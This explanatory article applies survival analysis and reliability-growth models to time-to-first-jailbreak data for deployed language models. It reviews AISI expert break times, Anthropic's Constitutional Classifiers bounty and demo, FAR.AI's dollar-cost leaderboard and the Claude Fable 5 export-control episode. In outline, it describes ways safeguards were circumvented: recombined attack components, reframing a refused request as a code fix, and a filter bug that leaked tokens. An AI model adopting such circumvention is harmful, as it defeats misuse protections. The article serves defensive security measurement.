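# Estimating how many jailbreak flaws remain in a deployed AI model from time-to-first-break data

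## What is a first-break record meant to tell us?

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to make them refuse some requests, above all requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets the model to give such help anyway. Developers, government testers and outside researchers look for jailbreaks before and after a model's release, and many of them record how long the search took. Statisticians have two sets of methods for such records. Survival analysis studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Reliability growth models use the timing of a product's past failures to predict future ones as engineers find and repair its faults. If these methods work for jailbreaks, a developer could estimate how much weakness remains in a model after repairing everything the testers found.

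The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* uses *safeguards* to mean the technical measures developers use to keep people from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The institute is a British government body that attacks commercial models by arrangement with their makers. A well-defended model has several layers of safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who trains the model to refuse, runs one filter on each request and another on each answer, bans suspicious accounts, checks identities so that banned users cannot easily return, and pays for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks.

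A *red team* is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its flaws. A *flaw* is a weakness that one repair would remove. It differs from a jailbreak because a hundred differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same gap in one filter.

Red teams care most about the *universal jailbreak*, a reusable one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, though testers disagree about what counts as "most". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a simple procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would have given. The same attack may count as a break for one tester but not for another, so a time to first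 break means little without the tester's definition.

### What goes into the log

An attack log needs at least four entries per attempt. For one model it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Attacker | Model version | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert contractor | 1 | 12 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Expert contractor | 1 | 30 hours | None; contract ended |
| Volunteer, no experience | 1 | 6 hours | None; gave up |
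| Expert contractor | 2, after a repair | 9 hours | None; developer replaced the version |

Testers often don't record their effort, and without it the rest of the record is hard to use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that a count of failures becomes a rate only when someone has also recorded the exposure. In their example, four companies testing self-driving cars in California reported 479 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, and ranking the companies by raw count gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For jailbreaks, the counterpart of mileage is effort, measured in expert hours, attempts, queries or money. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, similarly suggest counting calls to an algorithm instead of calendar time.

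The version matters for a related reason. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability expires when the model or the tools around it change. If a developer retrains the filters every night, twelve hours of attack spread over a fortnight are spent on a series of slightly different systems.

### One attacker, one version

Suppose a single expert contractor is trying to break one fixed version of a model. As long as the contractor hasn't succeeded yet, the chance of a break in the next hour is 5%.

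The *time to first break*, T, is the effort the contractor spends up to the first successful jailbreak. Counted in whole hours:

T = the smallest k for which hour k brings a successful jailbreak

The *hazard* is the chance of a break in the next unit of effort, given none so far:

h(k) = P(T = k | T ≥ k), here 0.05 for every k

The *survival function* is the probability that no break has occurred by a given amount of effort. To survive t hours the system has to survive each of them in turn, so the hourly chances of survival multiply:

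S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), here 0.95^t

The system is still unbroken after 10 hours with probability 0.60, and after 40 hours with probability 0.13. So although the average time to first break is 20 hours, about one contractor in eight would work a full 40-hour week without finding a break.

*Censoring* means knowing only that a break had not happened by the time observation ended. If the contractor's budget runs out after C hours, the log holds

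Y = min(T, C), together with a note of whether a break occurred

An entry of "30 hours, none" therefore means that T > 30, not that T is 30 or infinite. FAR.AI's leaderboard has two such entries. Its automated attacks found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

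The constant 5% hazard is a simplification. Real attackers tend to start with publicly known tricks, so the hazard may be high in the first hour and much lower once they have tried them all. The formula for S(t) allows for this because each hour has its own h.

### Three quantities that come apart

People who ask how secure a model is may want the number of residual flaws, meaning those that remain after the developer has repaired the ones found so far. They may instead want the hazard for a specified kind of attacker, such as an expert with full-time access or a novice with a laptop, or the probability that anyone breaks the system during deployment. Researchers often switch between these quantities in published results without saying so.

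The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which means that each system had at least one flaw. The report also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known vulnerability, and more than 7 hours to break the second using a newly developed attack. These times are evidence about the hazard when the attacker is an expert, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

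The institute puts the gap between the two systems at about 40-fold, but that estimate rests on one time per system. Assuming a constant hazard, a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from roughly 1 to roughly 1,600. The second system was very probably harder to break, but two observations are too few to establish by how much. Neither finding gives the chance that a member of the public will break either system in its first year.

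FAR.AI's leaderboard mixes the quantities in a different way. Its main measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. This measure is close to a hazard for a low-effort attacker, with effort measured in dollars. The leaderboard also reports "hundreds of reliable jailbreaks" against the two weakest models. These could all exploit a handful of flaws, because FAR.AI's toolkit makes its attacks by recombining a stock of building blocks. The count also depends on the attacker's expertise, which FAR.AI reports increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

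An example shows how far the quantities can diverge. System A has ten flaws, and an expert hits each one on average once in 100,000 hours of trying. System B has one flaw, which an expert hits on average once in 100 hours. If each hour is an independent try, the hazard h is very nearly the sum of the hit rates when they are this small. The chance that anyone breaks the system in E total hours of attack by all attackers is then 1 − (1 − h)^E.

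| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual flaws | 10 | 1 |
| Hazard per expert hour | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that one expert breaks it in 40 hours | 0.4% | 33% |
| Chance that anyone breaks it in 400 hours of attack | 4% | 98% |
| Chance that anyone breaks it in 40,000 hours of attack | 98% | Over 99.9% |

By flaw count, A is ten times worse. To a lone expert with a week to spend it is about eighty times safer. Then the last row takes most of that comfort away, because a thousand experts with a week each will almost certainly get into A as well. The hazard did not change between those rows. Only the amount of attacking did, and that is a fact about the world outside the model. (The independence assumption is doing some work here. If the thousand experts all try the same list of tricks from the same forum, their 40,000 hours are worth far fewer.)

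Repairs can also change the flaw count and the hazard by very different amounts. If one system had all eleven flaws, fixing the easy one would cut the flaw count by 9%, from eleven to ten, and the hazard by 99%. Fixing the ten hard ones instead would cut the flaw count by 91% and the hazard by 1%. A developer who reported only "flaws repaired" would look much more diligent in the second case. Different flaw counts can also produce the same first-break times. If an expert hit each of ten flaws once in 1,000 hours, the first-break times would be the same as for B's single flaw.

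### Who needs the numbers

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The essay, published in November 2026, disclosed that Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models because of such tests. The pause was to last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for forbidden requests and answers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The six-week delay in that headline was a separate decision about training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over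 safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei attributed the delay to no specific incident.

The quoted sentence doesn't specify a unit for its standard, and the unit would be different for each of the three quantities. Anthropic could end the pause when it believes fewer than some number of flaws remain, when a skilled red-teamer needs more than some number of hours to break the model, or when the chance that anyone will break it during its expected life falls below some percentage. System A would easily pass the second test but could fail the other two.

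Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed account of how red-team hours could inform a release decision. Their hypothetical developer estimates expected harm per year by multiplying the number of serious misuse attempts, the damage from a successful one, and the probability of success averaged over how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce this harm by making each attempt take longer, and the developer uses the red team's records to estimate how much longer. The developer releases the model only if the estimated harm is below a threshold set in advance. Red-teaming continues after release because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimate rises towards the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

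This calculation includes the number of attackers and their persistence, but not the number of flaws. No attack log contains those first two figures, and Clymer and colleagues rely on a survey of experts' judgement for them. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems fair. But the model does distinguish a break from a disaster. In one simulation with example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

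The flaw count matters most to the engineers who fix the flaws. If two remain, another month of testing might be enough to find and fix them. If there are two hundred, redesigning the safeguards is probably better than patching flaws one at a time. Other groups need different numbers. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the AI Security Institute, which tests the models, wants thresholds on measured safeguard strength to make decisions about deployment and access transparent. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write a minimum standard into public procurement and direct limited testing budgets to the models and domains that most need scrutiny. Comparing hazards under one fixed kind of attacker would be enough for those purposes.

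All of these people would have much the same data: the model version, amount of effort and outcome for each of a modest number of attackers, whom someone chose and paid. Which of the three quantities can we estimate from first-break data, and under what assumptions?

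## Can a security breach be measured like a software failure?

In the early 1990s, security grades mostly described how a system had been built. The levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, for example, depended on design features likely to make a system secure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that nobody could tell from such a level how a system would behave under attack, or even whether a higher-rated system was really more secure than a lower-rated one. Reliability engineers could already estimate how often a program would fail from the failures they had seen, and Littlewood and colleagues proposed doing the same for security breaches.

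### The analogy, term by term

In reliability theory, a fault is roughly a subset of the inputs a program could receive, and the program fails when someone supplies one of them. The failure rate depends on who uses the program and for what, so it always describes a program in a particular usage environment. Littlewood and colleagues translated each of these terms into security, and the right-hand column below extends the translation to language models.

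| Software reliability | Computer security | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Breach | Successful jailbreak |
| Fault | Vulnerability | Flaw in the safeguards |
| Usage environment | The population of attackers and what they do, plus normal use | Everyone trying to jailbreak the model, plus ordinary users |
| Execution time | Effort spent by attackers | Expert hours, attempts, queries or money |
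| Time to next failure | Effort to next breach | Effort to first break of a fixed version |

Their definition of a breach is behaviour that departs from the system's security requirements, including unwritten ones. An event that surprises the owner can therefore count as a breach after the fact. This definition is sensible for engineering but makes the statistics awkward, because the number of breaches in an old log can rise when someone changes their mind about what counts as one.

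A footnote restricts their definition of "effort to next breach" to the first breach that uses a particular vulnerability. This restriction matters a good deal for jailbreak data. Once an attacker has found a way in, many more breaches may follow in a cluster, with almost no effort. Counting them all would make the system appear to be failing faster and faster, even though the attacker had found only one flaw. The hundreds of jailbreaks that FAR.AI reported against its weakest models would need sorting by flaw before anyone could treat them as a series of failures.

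### Effort instead of time

Software can fail by accident whenever it is running, so running time is usually a fair measure of how much testing it has had through use. But a nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so reliability engineers may prefer to measure its chance of failure per demand rather than its failure rate per year.

Clock time works much less well for deliberate attacks. A system full of holes can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it, and its clean record then means nothing. Attackers can also make progress while the target's clock stands still, by studying at home or practising on a different system. Littlewood and colleagues even consider bribery, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe and hardly at all on how long the offer takes. They concluded that effort should play the part of time, and they wanted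 it to reflect money, hours, experience and ability together. They wrote the survival function as

R(e) = P(E > e)

where E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach.

The owner of a system, though, usually wants to know about next year. A forecast in calendar time needs two random processes, one for breaches per unit of effort and another for how much effort attackers spend per unit of time. If A(t) is the total effort that attackers have spent by date t, and the hazard per unit of effort doesn't depend on who spends it or when, then

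P(no breach by date t) = the average of R(A(t)) over everything A(t) might turn out to be

Suppose the hazard is a constant 1% per hour of attack, and attackers will spend either 10 or 190 hours on the model next month, with equal probability. The model has a 90% chance of surviving 10 hours of attack and a 15% chance of surviving 190, so its overall chance of surviving the month is about 53%. A developer who used the average of 100 hours would get 37%, which is too low, and would miss that nearly all the risk comes from the 190-hour case.

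Littlewood and colleagues set the effort process aside because data on it are hard to get and depend heavily on circumstances. They also thought it more natural to treat security as a system's ability to withstand a stated amount of attack than to average over everything attackers might do. This keeps the problem manageable, but red-team hours can't be used to forecast next year's breaches without an estimate of how hard people outside will try. That is why the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues had to survey experts.

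### Should the hazard stay constant?

Reliability engineers often assume a constant hazard, and they have a reason. If each input has the same small, independent chance of causing a failure, the number of inputs up to the first failure follows a geometric distribution, which becomes an exponential distribution as the chance shrinks. The exponential is the distribution with a constant hazard:

R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the hazard per unit of effort

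The result still holds if the chance of failure differs from input to input and neighbouring inputs are related, as long as that chance doesn't drift over time and the dependence between inputs is limited.

Attackers can violate both conditions. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first and then the weaker ones, which makes the hazard fall. Learning from failures makes it rise. Littlewood and colleagues use password guessing to show how valuable failed attempts can be. If there are 1,000 possible passwords and the attacker never repeats a guess, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance rises to 1% after 900 failures and 10% after 990. Even before breaking in, the attacker could sell the list of wrong guesses to someone else, who would start from there.

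If the two tendencies roughly cancel, which they might, a constant hazard would be an adequate approximation. This is not guaranteed, and the paper leaves it as a question for experiment.

They also doubted that survival has to fall to zero as effort grows. An attacker might reasonably believe that some systems will never yield. If there is a 20% chance that a system has no vulnerability this attacker could ever find, then

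R(e) = 0.2 + 0.8 exp(−λe)

and the curve levels off at 0.2. An exponential model excludes that possibility before anyone looks at the data.

If several attackers are independent, equally skilled and succeed purely at random, the probability of surviving all of them is exp(−λ × total effort), so the owner needs to know only the total. Forty volunteers with an hour each would then pose the same risk as one contractor with a 40-hour week. The paper calls this "not very interesting" and goes on to consider which division of a fixed amount of effort an owner would least like. One answer might be a long series of brief attacks by different people. Each person's hazard may fall as they run out of good ideas, but each newcomer starts with their own best ideas. The combined hazard could therefore look fairly steady to the owner, provided the attackers don't all have the same ideas.

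### Students as attackers

Littlewood and colleagues suggested testing such questions by having "tame" attackers target a real system. Some of the group had already begun a pilot with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) repeats the analogy and briefly describes the pilot. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), a report by the same four researchers, describes it in detail.

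The students attacked 22 workstations that shared one file server, while other people went on using the system as normal. They were in their final year of computer engineering and also spent their free time on computers. Each had an ordinary user account. The rules required them to work alone and to file a form for every attack and every breach. At first the researchers announced no end date, because a deadline might change how the students spent their effort. After about a month they set one, because hardly anyone was still attacking.

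Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 of them filed at least one report. Over seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. The researchers had worried that nobody would get in. The most common method worked for all nine students who tried it.

There were plenty of breaches, but the effort behind them was hard to measure. In one password-guessing run, a program ran for about 24 hours on 22 machines and found seven passwords. The effort could be counted as 24 hours, as 528 machine-hours, or as the time the student spent setting it up. It was also unclear how much of the effort belonged to whoever had written the program, which was publicly available. Olovsson and colleagues could not find a way to combine such things into one number. Even the simple entries were unreliable. Some students reported only their time at the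 keyboard and left out the planning, and students disagreed about what counted as one attack or one breach, so the researchers warned against reading much into the totals.

It is also unclear whose effort to count when jailbreaking is automated. FAR.AI's dollar figures provide a common unit, but they measure only the cost of running an existing toolkit.

A second problem was that very few students tried further methods after one or two breaches, which matters for any attempt to record several breaches per attacker. Many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the server, and some seemed disappointed that it had been so easy. To measure the time to the next breach, the researchers would have had to repair each hole for the student who found it and leave it open for everyone else. They thought this was probably the ideal design but almost certainly too difficult. It should be easier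 with a language model, because a developer can give each tester a separate version.

### Three phases and an exponential curve

The best evidence for a constant hazard comes from a later Chalmers experiment. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divided the attack process into three phases:

- In the *learning phase*, attackers are still finding out how to attack, and they seldom succeed.
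- In the *standard attack phase*, they use known methods, and they succeed much more often.
- In the *innovative attack phase*, they have to think of something new, and the chance of success drops again.

In a companion article, *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) attribute breaches in the learning phase more to luck than to deliberate action. In the standard phase, breaches seemed statistically alike, and the working times between them fitted an exponential distribution. If that is right, the ordinary tools of reliability engineering could apply to the standard phase.

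Jonsson and Olovsson's sample consisted of 24 students working in 12 pairs, with only the pairs' combined results analysed, according to *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected for IT security testing* (Guard, Crossland and colleagues, 2004). An exponential distribution requires the process to be stationary, meaning here that the time to the next breach doesn't depend on how many came before. Jonsson and Olovsson tested this assumption and found no reason to reject it, but they named two effects that could have violated it and been too small to show up in their data. Guard and colleagues thought the sample was too small for any substantial generalisation, and planned a larger replication in which each student would work alone for 40 hours while an observer recorded the times.

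The choice of attackers also limits the result. The Chalmers researchers wanted to see how well the system held up against its normal users, so they deliberately avoided professionals, who would already have known most of its weaknesses. Jailbreak testers often want to see how a model holds up against skilled attackers instead. An expert red-teamer may skip the learning phase, get through the standard methods in an afternoon and spend the rest of the contract in the innovative phase, where the Chalmers data are least useful.

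For first-break records the important detail is that the exponential curve describes times *between* breaches in the middle phase. The time to the *first* break includes the learning. Suppose a novice spends 10 hours learning, with no chance of success, and after that has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour. The first break then takes 20 hours on average. An analyst who assumes a constant hazard from the start and has a large pile of these first-break times will estimate it at 0.05 per hour, half the rate that applies once people know what they are doing:

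| | Constant-hazard estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 5 hours | 78% | 100% |
| Chance of surviving 40 hours | 14% | 5% |
| Average further effort to the next break | 20 hours | 10 hours |

The last row could badly mislead a developer. If the developer repairs the first flaw and the same novice breaks the model again after 10 more hours, the repair seems to have made the model less secure, even though only the novice has changed.

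Later modellers adopted these ideas faster than anyone collected data for them. *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets* (Houmb and Sallhammar, 2005) describes a simulation in which an attack must pass through two random delays, the first of which can represent the learning phase and the second the standard attack phase. The user has to supply the lengths of those delays from data, expert opinion or both. The paper leaves an extensive example for future work. By 2005, twelve years after the original proposal, several other models had also included the concept of mean effort to a security failure.

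### Where the analogy strains

Ordinary users run into faults by accident, but attackers look for them deliberately. Attackers also remember what they find, abandon a line of attack once it seems exhausted, and invent attacks that nobody, including themselves, had imagined when they started. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that security would therefore never offer the fixed pattern of use that reliability models assume. Their partial answer was that the system's owner may be unable to tell a clever attack from a perverse accident, since both appear as an input that nobody had planned for.

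This answer justifies using probability to express the owner's uncertainty, but it does much less to justify extrapolating from a past failure rate. That rate predicts future failures because the software keeps receiving the same sort of inputs, and attackers may change the inputs they send.

What the owner fails to see matters as well. Littlewood and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who sees every breach, including those that the owner misses. A security test can bring the owner closer to that view, and the owner could use it to correct the picture in normal operation. Say a red team breaks a model ten times and the developer's monitors notice six. If the monitors later flag 30 breaks by the public, the true number might be about 50. (This assumes that the public's breaks are as easy to notice as the red team's. Anyone who wants to avoid a ban has a reason to make that false.)

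A more basic objection is that software is too brittle to have a measurable strength. Safes are rated for how long they resist a burglar, but if a security program contains a bug, one well-placed attack can defeat it entirely. Extra layers help less if the attacker can work on them separately, because the effort needed to break each layer only adds up. If every layer is weak, there still isn't much strength to measure. For example, suppose three layers each let through one attempt in a hundred. An attacker who has to get past all three at once, without learning which layer stopped the last attempt, needs about a million attempts on average, compared with about 300 for an attacker who can defeat them one at a time.

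The objection is right that a system's strength can vanish quickly. The AI Security Institute's 10-minute break relied on a publicly known vulnerability, so the time excludes the work of discovering it. The same system might have taken far longer to break a week before the vulnerability was published. An effort-to-break figure therefore depends on public knowledge as well as the system, and it needs a date. But the effort can still be measured even if it is small and can drop suddenly, as the institute did when it timed the break. How far the point about layers applies to language models depends on what attackers can observe. Someone who has downloaded a model can study it offline for as long as they like, while someone using it through a company's website may see only a refusal and have to guess which safeguard produced it.

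Littlewood and colleagues noted that attempts to evaluate software that must almost never fail had been "notably unsuccessful", whereas methods for more modest levels of reliability had worked. They recommended that security measurement also start with modest requirements, because only then would researchers see enough breaches to learn anything.

Jailbreaks are a promising subject by that standard because testers have already found so many. But the standard concerns only how rare breaches are, regardless of how much harm one could do. Developers put their strongest safeguards around biological and chemical weapons, where they would most like a trustworthy estimate. If those safeguards work, testers will find the fewest breaks there, which leaves the least data for making that estimate.

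## What records of time to first jailbreak exist?

Testers have jailbroken many models but seldom publish how much work it took, partly for contractual reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction but make them keep their findings secret. Anthropic's secrecy rules cover even flaws it has already fixed. Other developers may not answer reports. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

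Four public records contain at least some information about effort, though one of them barely qualifies.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times of 10 minutes and 7 hours come from tests of two leading systems, which it has not named. In each test, an expert looked for a universal attack that would make the system comply with a high proportion of requests for help with biological misuse. The institute measured only whether the systems complied, and cautions that the answers may not have been accurate or usable by a novice.

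In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. In its own charts of these comparisons, the institute counts only attacks that extract information nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. This test is stricter than the one used for the 10-minute and 7-hour figures, so the two sets of times can't be compared directly.

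Differences between companies also make the institute's best-known result, the 40-fold rise in expert time, harder to interpret. In a summary, the UK government describes it as a change "between model generations", which sounds like one product line getting better. The institute says only that the two systems came out six months apart. If different companies made them, much of the rise could come from comparing a developer that invests in safeguards with one that doesn't, since Davies found a tenfold gap among models of about the same age.

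Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team invents more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. An hour of expert attack was therefore probably harder to withstand in the later test than in the earlier one, which would mean the defenses improved more than the attack times suggest.

The main gap in these records is that the institute has published only about half a dozen times to first jailbreak, which it picked to illustrate contrasts. It presumably has many more, because it has studied more than 30 systems since November 2023 and has broken every one whose safeguards it tested. It also has not published how many people worked on each attack or how much practice they had on similar systems.

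### A week of public attacks on Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that a model generates from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. People have attacked these filters in two separate exercises, whose figures are easy to confuse.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a private bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody succeeded in two months, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. They used usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported, to estimate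 the total time spent. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the lower end of that interval.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it was due to a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the error was in the surrounding software, not in the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but someone recording the time to first break of the whole system should probably count it, since the participant still got the forbidden text.

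The often-quoted 3,700 hours belong to the other exercise, a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) invited anyone to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, which makes this the closest thing in public to a first-break experiment on a fixed version. (The prizes did change. Anthropic added $10,000 and $20,000 awards two days in, and eventually paid out $55,000.)

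The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got all eight answers. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attack fed the model parts of one answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Two more people passed seven questions, which would meet FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters if each had used a single reusable attack.

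Who counts as an attacker is just as uncertain. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the 3,700 hours cover only the 339 people who passed at least one question, a filter meant to pick out those with jailbreaking experience. Altogether 13,960 people tried the demonstration, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The filter works on results, so it removes anyone who spent a weekend on the first question and failed. Dividing the hours by the breaks gives very different answers depending on these two choices:

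| What counts as a break | Breaks | Hours per break, 339 participants | Hours per break, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | 1,850 | 5,000 |
| All eight questions answered | 4 | 925 | 2,500 |

The largest figure is eleven times the smallest, and all six come from the same week of attacks on the same system. None of them is a time to first break, because the totals include work that people did after the first success. Anthropic has not published how long each participant spent, including the winners, or explained how it estimated the 3,700 hours. Sharma and colleagues used their log-based method on the earlier programme.

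The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in one respect. Participants could submit each answer to an automated grader and learn at once whether it was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Grading errors affected few results. Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

### What $58 buys

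*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's dollar figures, describes 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from 67 building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran them against four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

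Timm and colleagues tested each attack in up to three rounds per domain. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests to reach the second round, and on at least half of 24 new requests to reach the third, which used the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of those in any one domain.

The headline prices come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent on the random search ÷ universal jailbreaks found

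FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. This implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The search continued after the first success, so the costs per jailbreak are averages over the whole search and don't show how long the first break took.

According to the technical report, an attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

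Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. Their simulated attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, drops those that fail on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. Roughly,

expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before a success

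with an upward correction if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea. This is closer to a time to first break, though it is a calculation and nobody actually carried out the search that way.

The estimated price of breaking a model in one domain depends heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5's cyber domain, the announcement gives $24, while the simulated attacker pays $206, or $954 without the quick screening. That 40-fold range is as large as the difference in expert time between the institute's two systems. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings that Timm and colleagues tried, which is a good reason to trust the ranking more than the prices.

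The figure of about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound, not an amount anyone spent. The search found no successes against either model, and with no successes the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore assume that the pool could have been expected to yield about three successes, the most that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. This gives a bound of $14,200. The same figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it cannot show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

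The automated judge may partly explain some of those empty results. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels, it had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it misses a third of successes at random, an attack that works on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed. The misses may not be random, since the judge could be worst at recognising half-useful answers, and it did pass ten hand-built attacks in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Still, "none found" is a weaker result in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11% of real successes.

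The dollar figures don't include the attacker's skill or the work of building the toolkit. Skill made a large difference. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks. The search also excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses, such as the automated attack Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

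By early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also worked on the leaderboard. The article doesn't give the effort involved, so the jailbreak can't be placed on the leaderboard's scale, but it is a reason to read that model's row with caution.

### Did anyone break Claude Fable 5 in June?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

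The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

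The White House treated this as a break. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that a trusted partner had "come forward with a jailbreak" and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A *minor* jailbreak gets past the filters but yields only help that is very unlikely to be harmful. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic graded the Amazon technique as minor because, it said, much weaker models could do the same things. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of 30 June.

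Katie Moussouris, who created bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, doubts that it was a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked three Claude models to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders make such requests every day, that no safeguard failed when the model answered them, and that removing the ability would only make the model worse at repairing software.

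Hers is the most specific public account, but few people can check it, because the paper is private and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She was also campaigning to have the controls lifted. An obvious objection to her account is that Fable 5 refused a request in one form and then gave help that produced much the same result when asked in another, which is what many testers mean by a jailbreak.

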